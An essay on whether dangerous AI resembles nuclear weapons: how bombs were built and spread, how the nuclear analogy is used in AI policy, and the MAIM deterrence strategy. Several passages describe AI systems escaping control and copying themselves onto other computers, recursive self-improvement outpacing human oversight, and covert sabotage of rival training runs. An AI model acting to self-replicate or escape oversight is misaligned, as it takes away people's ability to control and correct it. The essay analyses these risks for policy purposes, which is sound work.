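# Comparing dangerous AI with nuclear weapons: does it need people to spread and grow more harmful?

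## How people build, spread, improve and use nuclear weapons

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compares it to nuclear weapons. Some people use the comparison to argue that governments can contain AI much as they contained the bomb. Others reply that AI is more dangerous because it may eventually copy itself, improve itself and do harm with no person involved, which no warhead can do. Still others think the comparison is mistaken because AI is a technology with uses across the economy, not a weapon.

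Much of this disagreement is about how much human action it takes to build, spread, improve and use a dangerous technology. Nuclear weapons depend on people at all four steps, though for different reasons at each.

### Building

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei in a chain reaction. Very few substances can sustain such a reaction explosively. The ones that bomb makers use, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, go by the name of fissile material, and nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one or the other. (A hydrogen bomb, which also fuses light nuclei together, still needs a fission bomb to set it off.)

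Nuclear weapons use highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both have to be produced. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share to about 90 per cent. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward. Operators feed the slightly enriched gas into the next centrifuge and repeat the process through a long series of machines. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reported that the rotors spin at more than 100,000 revolutions a minute, near the limit of what engineers can keep intact. Plutonium forms when uranium in a reactor absorbs neutrons, and workers then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine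 Asterisk in 2023 that these two materials are the limiting factor for nuclear weapons, and that the plants producing them therefore need special scrutiny.

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about two billion dollars at the time, most of it spent on plants for fissile material. Even so, after a year of operation the United States had only enough uranium-235 for the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and would not have had enough for another until January 1946, according to Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

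Designing the bomb was harder than the physicists expected. The first plan for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory set up to design it, provided for eighteen theoretical and experimental physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The worst setback came in 1944, when the staff found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simple gun design they had planned, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. The plutonium would have begun its chain reaction too early and fizzled. They turned to implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a plutonium core from all sides at once. For this they had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, fire detonators almost simultaneously, and shape plutonium, a metal no one had handled in quantity before.

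In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a good deal of this learning cannot pass from one country to another on paper. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which nobody has fully put into words and perhaps nobody could. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers spoke of "judgment", a feel for which calculations to trust and which small changes matter, and said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft and found it impossible. By one interviewee's count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if such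 people retired without successors, the world would in an important though qualified sense have "uninvented" the bomb, and anyone who wanted it back would have to go through something like the original invention.

The history gives this argument fair support, with some complications. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out simply to copy it, with top priority from Stalin, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken over the original, as Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounted for newspaper readers. But much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, so the four years do not measure missing know-how alone. A cleaner case is the second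 American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and their first two test devices failed. One did not even knock over the tower it stood on, and Dennis relates that observers from Los Alamos recorded the Livermore team trying to pull the tower down with a jeep. (The Livermore designers were also trying out novel materials and techniques, which cannot have helped.)

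Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure, but probably does not stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also allowed that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Without fissile material, however, even a skilled programme cannot build a bomb.

### Spreading

Specialists call the spread of nuclear weapons to new states horizontal proliferation, and the growth and improvement of existing arsenals vertical proliferation. In the early 1960s most forecasters expected a great deal of horizontal proliferation. In *The President's News Conference* (March 1963), Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the bomb.

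By the latest count, nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and waiting to be dismantled.

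Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and his figures described what might happen if the effort failed, so it would be too quick to call him wrong. He also did not overestimate by much the number of states that would be able to build the bomb. According to Robichaud's *Asterisk* essay, about two dozen countries keep some capacity to build one as a hedge, and they have not used it mainly because their governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. Pressure from allies, export controls, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) all influenced those decisions. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them.

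Efforts to limit vertical proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals, have been less successful. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year, though part of that increase reflects better information about Russian forces. China's arsenal grew from around 600 warheads to about 620. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and fissile material for at least 30 more, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

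When nuclear technology crosses borders, people carry it, and the best-documented carrier is the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Breivik and Toft (2007) reconstructed his case from press reports and open government sources in *The A. Q. Khan network*, written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. Because he knew several languages, his employers had him translate secret documents on centrifuge design, and they left him unsupervised with the documents for sixteen days. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan "on vacation" and did not return. He is thought to have taken designs, assembly instructions and a list of about a hundred suppliers.

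The list mattered as much as the designs because Pakistan lacked the industry to make the parts. Two Dutch companies sold it 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes, although their government had asked them not to. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, according to the Carnegie Endowment's chronology (2005), but the machines kept breaking down and the Kahuta plant was not fully working until 1984.

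Khan then began using his buying network to sell. In 1987, in a hotel room in Dubai, Iranian officials paid around $3 million for a set of designs. According to an account on openDemocracy, Iran struggled to build centrifuges from them and came back in 1993 for a larger deal that included machines and parts, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have predicted. For Libya, the largest customer, the network ordered components from workshops in several countries, relabelled them in Dubai and shipped them on. One Malaysian factory took a $13 million order for 25,000 parts, and its employees told the police they had thought the parts were for the gas industry. In October 2003, searchers found centrifuge components bound for Libya on the freighter BBC China in an Italian port, and four months later Khan confessed on television. He also named North Korea as a customer, which North Korea denies.

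A trade of this kind needs engineers, machinists, brokers, shippers and bankers, and any one of them may talk or make a mistake. That gave governments many chances to stop Khan's trade, but for years they did not take them. Dutch intelligence was watching him in the early 1970s, and American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that the surveillance could continue. By 1989 the CIA knew of the sale to Iran, but its analysts thought it was a one-off, according to Treverton and Arms in *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*. Because nuclear weapons depend on people, their spread is slow and visible, but governments may still fail to act on what they see.

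### Improving

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equal to the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as powerful.

Most of that increase came from one design change. In 1951 the American scientists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed using a fission bomb to compress and heat a separate charge of fusion fuel, and Soviet designers later arrived at the same arrangement independently. After that, people improved the weapons by designing a device, building it, exploding it and working out what had happened. "We test and test and test," Kennedy said, "and you finally get weapons which are increasingly sophisticated." He wanted a test ban partly because the improvement would slow without tests.

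Computers took over much of the calculation, but weapons development still needed designers and tests. By the 1980s an American computer program for weapons design had between 100,000 and a million lines of code. According to MacKenzie, designers told him and Spinardi that it still left out major physics, and that a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield was pretty good. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests checked the models of an explosion rather than a particular weapon. Predictions could be far off, as in 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that yielded 15 megatons instead of the roughly 6 its designers expected.

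A warhead deteriorates unless people maintain it, because its materials age. Dennis describes nuclear weapons as fragile objects that cost millions if not billions of dollars a year to keep in existence. The Soviet Union never put its 50-megaton bomb into service, and since then states have worked more on the accuracy, range and survival of their missiles than on bigger explosions. That work is slow. The next American land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost, and Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule, according to Kristensen and Korda.

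### Using

People choose the targets of nuclear weapons and must order any launch. In the United States only the president can give that order, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all Russian or American, are on high alert so that crews can carry out a launch order within minutes. Leaders warned of an attack have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify the warning and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

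Accidents and false alarms complicate the claim that nuclear weapons do harm only when people decide to use them. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. In 1979 a training scenario entered the American warning system and for some minutes looked like a Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that missiles were on their way from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. No accident has yet produced a nuclear explosion, and no false alarm has led to a launch. But people might still start a nuclear war because a machine gave them false information.

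Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, sees a growing consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in a nuclear launch. That concerns whether armed forces should put AI into their nuclear command systems, which is a separate question from how AI compares with nuclear weapons.

### The AI side of the comparison

An AI model is a computer program that developers train rather than write rule by rule. During training, the program processes huge quantities of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside it, until its output becomes useful. These numbers are called the model weights, and they fit in a file. Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train or run a model. If Robichaud is right, it is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, but running a copy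 takes far less, so anyone with the file and enough chips can use the model without repeating the training. Models whose weights are published for anyone to download are called open-weight models. An AI agent pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, while a simple chatbot only answers questions. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's terms, a file of weights is entirely explicit knowledge. A copy of the file is the finished model, whereas Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only a description of a bomb, and it then needed four years and a new industry to build one.

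## Who compares AI with nuclear weapons, and for what purpose

### From a warning to a race

The comparison became a regular part of public debate in 2023. In May of that year, some of the leading scientists in machine learning signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced models, also signed. Read literally, the statement is about how large the danger is and how much attention it deserves. It does not imply that AI works like a bomb, and pandemics, which it also mentions, spread without anyone deciding that they should.

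Other public figures soon went further, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts. The businessman Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested an equivalent of the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Guterres and Altman were using the comparison to argue for control, and that requires more than a similar scale of danger, since an inspector must have something to inspect. (Altman's model regulates power stations and not weapons, a slide that also occurs in the scholarly literature.)

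The comparison has critics even when it is used only to show how serious the danger is. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects that the comparison brings back the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War. It suggests nuclear winter as a better image for AI, since both could disrupt global systems with uncertain knock-on effects, as disinformation and polarising algorithms arguably do already. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the fear of AI partly to films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, in which uncontrolled science endangers humanity. Such films may well explain why the comparison comes so readily to mind, but their influence does not show that the fear is mistaken, since the danger of nuclear war was real.

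By late 2024, people who wanted the United States to build AI faster were also making the comparison. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives two prominent examples. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the original project had enriched its uranium. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Wright's department, which also runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win.

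The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for people who want an AI race. Its scientists hurried because they feared a German bomb, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) points out that Hitler had decided against a similar rush in June 1942. His advisers expected a weapon to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany was short of materials and labour. The Americans could hardly have known this at the start, but the case shows that fear of a rival can drive a race even when the rival is barely competing. An opinion piece on Common Dreams concludes that outpacing rivals does not bring safety. The parallel with China is too weak to support that conclusion, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are visibly competing.

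AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, while the strategic value of AI grows by degrees. If so, no state can win an AI race the way the United States won the race for the bomb in 1945. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, leaves open the possibility that the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, might be able to break through any rival's cyber defences and disable its military command. The argument for a new Manhattan Project depends heavily on that possibility.

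The comparison also depends on the government being in charge. The former deputy energy secretary Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observed that private companies own most of the intellectual property in AI and make most of the investment, so no government can expect the monopoly that the US government had over the bomb.

Early in 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the American government turned this difference into a political question. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if AI is like nuclear weapons, private companies cannot expect to control how governments use it. He reasoned that property rights depend on the state's power to enforce them, and that a state will not let others control a real source of power. According to a summary in TBPN Digest (2026), Thompson thought the two technologies differed in other respects. Authorities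 can track and intercept fissile material, but not model weights. He also argued that AI had to begin in private companies because it costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which developers can recover only by selling to everyone. The investment firm a16z noted that the dispute escalated a day before the start of the American-Israeli war on Iran, which the United States justified mainly as a way to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

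Some writers use nuclear history to reassure readers about AI. Under the heading "We've Done This Before", a RealClearWorld article (2026) says that the response to an apocalyptic technology after 1945 was governance, citing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the creation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974. This precedent has some force for regulating companies at home, but it is much less helpful for controlling the spread of a technology abroad. The 1946 act gave American civilians authority over American atomic energy, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from getting the bomb three years later.

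### One analogy among dozens

These speakers could have compared AI with something other than nuclear weapons. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, surveyed the analogies in circulation in 2023. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that people have likened AI to climate change, the human brain, nuclear fission, the discovery of fire and first contact with aliens. Gibbons puts the number of analogies at more than fifty and thinks the nuclear one has "won out".

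A couple of the other comparisons would better fit the fear that AI will not need people to spread and grow more harmful. A fire spreads by itself once someone has lit it, and aliens would arrive with purposes of their own. The bomb brings to mind rival states, secrecy, scarce materials and an object that stays where its owners put it. Policymakers can also do without the nuclear comparison. Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law, and that the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development draw on ideas of responsible innovation. Nuclear models dominate mainly in proposals about global catastrophe and international security.

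### What scholars take from nuclear history

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works to see what scholars have learned for AI from the nuclear past. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War arms races. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing treaties or laws to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

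Those exclusions skew the sample towards people who expected to find something useful, because a scholar who thinks the analogy is worthless is unlikely to study a nuclear case in detail and then base a recommendation on it. The review is good evidence of how these scholars use nuclear history, but weaker evidence that others should do the same.

Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas, beginning with the early development of a transformative technology. Between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first test in 1945, a few physicists foresaw the bomb and tried to control or prevent it, and several authors see AI researchers in a similar position today. Katja Grace studied Leó Szilárd, who urged fellow physicists to keep their fission research secret, and found that his success was limited or ambiguous. Toby Ord cited the Soviet spies at Los Alamos to argue against proposals to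 postpone work on AI safety until just before powerful AI arrives. He expected that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak, and rivals would follow so closely that little time would remain for safety. Zaidi and Dafoe found that from 1944 to 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive, including the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

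The second area is international security and strategy, where authors borrow theory as well as history. Most of them avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI has many civilian uses. Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines the fears of nuclear rivals with the uncertainty of a patent race. In this model, investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner, and closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues started from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it runs on. Ding studied American cooperation with Russia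 and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex technologies required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

The third area is work on international institutions and agreements. Many of these works discuss the IAEA as a model, and most of those also stress its limits. The difficulty they discuss most often is verification, or how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Baker was among the more hopeful and thought verification might become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips.

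In the fourth area, domestic safety regulation, writers usually compare AI with a reactor rather than a bomb. Wasil and colleagues recommended a principle from nuclear regulation under which developers must demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. Others drew on the nuclear industry's liability rules and its system for reporting accidents and near misses. Hatz calls this group of works quite optimistic, which is understandable because the operator of a power station, unlike a state that wants the bomb, is a known company at a fixed address and does not want an accident.

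Authors in all four areas justify the comparison with much the same similarities. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, can do great good and great harm, and matter to the balance of power. Many authors also think the possible harm is on a scale with few other precedents. They are just as consistent about the differences. AI is software rather than a physical object, it is developing faster, private companies lead the work, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. There has also been no event like Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger.

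Hatz's main finding is that much of this literature does not need the two technologies to be closely alike, because its authors are seldom looking for a policy to copy. She identifies three functions that the comparison has for them:

- It supplies a vocabulary for strategy. Terms such as deterrence and stability help people describe a competition precisely, including the ways in which it differs from the Cold War.
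- It supplies warnings about what fails. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to react in the same way to any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.
- It widens the range of conceivable policies. Statesmen once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so a comparable idea for AI is harder to dismiss as fantasy.

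On this view, even a difference between the two can be useful, because people learn about AI by working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for it.

### Which uses survive if AI needs no people to spread

Hatz is right that an analogy can be instructive without being close. But the differences she lists mostly concern how hard AI is to monitor and how many private actors are involved. She omits the possibility that AI might spread or improve without human help, which weakens the analogy in all three of its functions more than the differences she lists. Suppose an AI system could set up working copies of itself on other computers without human help, which researchers call self-replication.

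Strategic terms such as deterrence would then apply only until the AI spread. Deterrence means threatening someone who controls a weapon and has something to lose. The term fits two governments deciding whether to race, and also a threat to attack a data centre, which has an owner and a location. Once copies of the AI were running in many countries, on machines where nobody had knowingly put them, there would be no obvious government to threaten, and destroying the original data centre would leave the copies in place.

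Warnings about failure would hold up better. Secrets leak and one-sided treaties fail whether or not AI can copy itself. But people caused the failures in the nuclear record, including Klaus Fuchs, Abdul Qadeer Khan and the officials who watched Khan for years without stopping him. No warhead has ever copied itself, so the record has no example of the failure that matters most here. Someone who relied on that record alone would prepare for people who spread dangerous AI, but not for AI that spreads without them.

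If dangerous AI could spread and grow more harmful without people, the argument for considering drastic policies would be stronger, but the best-known one, an international monopoly on compute, would be much less effective. An international monopoly on fissile material would stop every later bomb as well as the first. A monopoly on compute could prevent someone from training a dangerous model, but it would do less about a model already running on chips outside the monopoly.

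The same test gives different results for each purpose that politicians and executives have in making the comparison. Those who mention nuclear war only to convey gravity can still do so, since a danger that spreads by itself is hardly less grave. The case for a race becomes much weaker. The winner of the race for the bomb owned weapons that did nothing until someone ordered their use, whereas the winner of an AI race might own something that acts without orders. Advocates of control would have a better reason for it but fewer means of achieving it. The claim that nuclear weapons offer a reassuring precedent is weakened most, because that precedent consists of eighty years' experience in governing people. Nuclear security, according to the Modern War Institute essay, "ultimately boils down to controlling people" through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also means controlling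 a system that might outwit its makers.

### Does the comparison distort policy?

*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode by LaRoche and Panda (2026), examines why AI's leading figures so often compare it with nuclear weapons. A cynical explanation is that the comparison is good for business. Likening a product to the atomic bomb advertises its power, and warning that a rival country may build it first gives an executive an argument for public money and light regulation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared selling advanced Nvidia chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A ban on such sales would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though he may still be right. The technology writer Siegler, who cites the remark, calls AI a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever suits their position, and would like people to stop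 using the nuclear analogy.

The cynical explanation is incomplete, however, because the comparison can seriously harm companies' interests. The clearest example is Thompson's argument that if AI really is like the bomb, the state has grounds to take control of it. Altman's proposed regulator would have had authority over OpenAI, although a cynic would reply that licences also keep out new competitors. And many of the people who write about the analogy do not work for AI companies but are specialists in nuclear policy, who have their own interest in keeping their expertise relevant.

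Gibbons is more concerned with the effect on government. She claims in her article's subtitle that nuclear analogies are "steering AI policy off course", and the Manhattan Project framing is one of her three targets. She wants the government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race leaves little of either. She keeps part of the analogy because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president with sole authority to launch or the head of an AI company deciding to release a model. As she describes it, the harm from a release comes later, when people use the model maliciously. This is misuse, harm that a person intends and carries out with the help of AI, so in her version of the comparison a person still takes the last step.

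Defenders of the analogy mostly concede that AI and nuclear weapons differ, but argue that comparing them is useful. Hatz replies that policymakers invoke nuclear weapons anyway, so scholars would do better to examine the comparison than to reject it. The Modern War Institute essay similarly defends using deterrence theory, if readers apply it with care, because nothing else in strategic studies covers mutual vulnerability and escalation as richly.

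Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws more practical lessons from the long history of nuclear verification: negotiators should avoid planning for the worst case, dull questions of definition are critical, and technical work should begin before a political opening seems likely. Panda and LaRoche also argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. These arguments rest on the same analogy as calls for a new Manhattan Project but reach very different conclusions. Gibbons's objection is strong against politicians who take mainly the idea of a race from nuclear history, but much weaker against people who study how inspectors worked.

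### Burnham's warning

Politicians can also warn that AI may stop depending on people, without mentioning nuclear weapons. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of the House of Commons that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction", in ways that people might not fully understand or be able to control. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. Burnham called it "a dangerous tipping point" and asked countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI out of the wrong hands. Britain will pursue this when it takes on the presidency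 of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, sent Burnham a letter, which he asked it to publish. Self (2026) quotes the letter in *Burnham*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun. The Modern War Institute essay predicts the same difficulty and contrasts it with the first Soviet nuclear test. British and American aircraft detected that test in the following days and weeks by catching radioactive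 particles in paper filters, though even then some senior officials in Washington did not believe it had happened.

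## The case that AI is like nuclear weapons and that its spread can be limited

If a dangerous technology needs people to spread it, governments can slow its spread by watching, deterring, paying or arresting those people. Those who apply this hopeful lesson from nuclear history to AI point to four similarities. Both technologies could kill on a vast scale. Both have civilian uses that nobody wants to give up, so a simple ban is unlikely. Nuclear weapons need fissile material and AI needs advanced chips, both of which are scarce and hard to make. In both cases, people such as ministers, company executives or smugglers decide who gets the technology.

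The argument holds even if governments fail to stop some attempts to spread the technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology for years, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. If rules on people and inputs make the spread of AI slow and expensive, they allow more time for defences and diplomacy.

Careful supporters make this claim conditionally. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) thinks AI may suit nuclear-style international control if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources "to acquire and use", and depends on physical assets that authorities can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he suggests the rules for genetic engineering as a better model. Today's leading models only partly meet the resource condition, because a copy is cheap to run.

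### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the fullest recent version of this position. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data. They accept that AI resembles electricity or the printing press in some ways, but they think those comparisons leave out the danger and prefer to compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technology.

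They see three threats: rival states, terrorists and other "rogue actors", and AI systems that escape control. They also reject three popular responses. Leaving AI unrestricted would give dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them. A voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think a new Manhattan Project would be even worse, because satellites would easily spot the site and China would not wait for the United States to finish. Theirs is the best-known attempt to base an AI strategy on nuclear history, yet they reject the nuclear precedent that American officials have liked most.

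Their own strategy has three parts, which they liken to Cold War deterrence, non-proliferation and containment. Great powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, cooperate to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, and compete in other ways, such as by making chips.

### How mutual assured AI malfunction would work

They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If the United States set out to build superintelligence, probably by handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, China would have two reasons to be afraid. If the Americans lost control of the result, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if they kept control, they might be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world. China would therefore rather stop the project before it succeeded, so it would spy on the developers to find out what to damage, and then damage it. The United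 States would do the same to a Chinese project. Once both governments understand this, neither has much to gain by starting.

Hendrycks and his co-authors rank the possible attacks from mild to severe. The mildest is espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, in which a bribed or blackmailed insider tampers with the weights, or hackers quietly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the victim may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. After that come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

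The resemblance to mutual assured destruction (MAD) is real, but the two forms of deterrence differ at each step:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The other side's cities and society | The other side's AI project and, in the last resort, other targets |
| What each side must see | A nuclear attack | What a rival is training, and how far it has got |
| What triggers action | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance, or a project that might escape control |
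| When the action comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM differs from MAD in timing. MAD rested mainly on retaliation, whereas MAIM requires a state to act on what it believes about a rival's unfinished work. The closer historical parallel is therefore a preventive attack on a nuclear programme, and the early record is not encouraging. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s, which they take as evidence that states think about such measures. But the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The Soviet programme also succeeded. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American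 intelligence and military planners.

Supporters of MAIM can answer that a leading AI project is much easier to find and damage than a secret weapons plant in Stalin's Soviet Union. It fills very large buildings above ground, and its staff use ordinary phones and office software. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues say that the great powers are already in the situation MAIM describes, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy.

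They do think the standoff needs to be maintained. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Similarly, governments would agree not to fortify data centres. They would build them far from cities, tell one another how they would respond to particular acts, and accept inspections, so that nobody attacked a site that only ran a consumer chatbot. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, by reading a developer's code and reporting only whether the site was breaking the rules. The standoff is supposed to end after a period of growth and better relations, when the powers would together supervise a slow, cautious approach to superintelligence.

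### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Critics first object that MAIM lacks a clear trigger. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that MAD works partly because everyone knows what a nuclear attack is, which gives it a clear red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, thinks MAIM frames the strategic situation correctly, but objects in *Refining MAIM* that its red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them.

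Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose something more definite than "a bid for dominance". They advise governments to ignore vague milestones such as human-level AI and watch for particular abilities, including fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research that people do with AI's help. It may be hard to notice when anyone reaches that point, though. AI companies already use AI to build their next models, as the AI Security Institute told the British prime minister, and the human share of the work could shrink a little each month. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves call setting thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no final solution.

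A state might also hide its project. They answer that building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be close to impossible. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals would have years to sabotage the construction. This argument is persuasive for a single enormous site, but less so for a project divided among many ordinary-looking ones, or if training comes to need far fewer chips. They allow for that last possibility and hope that AI inspectors would help, but they call the inspectors speculative.

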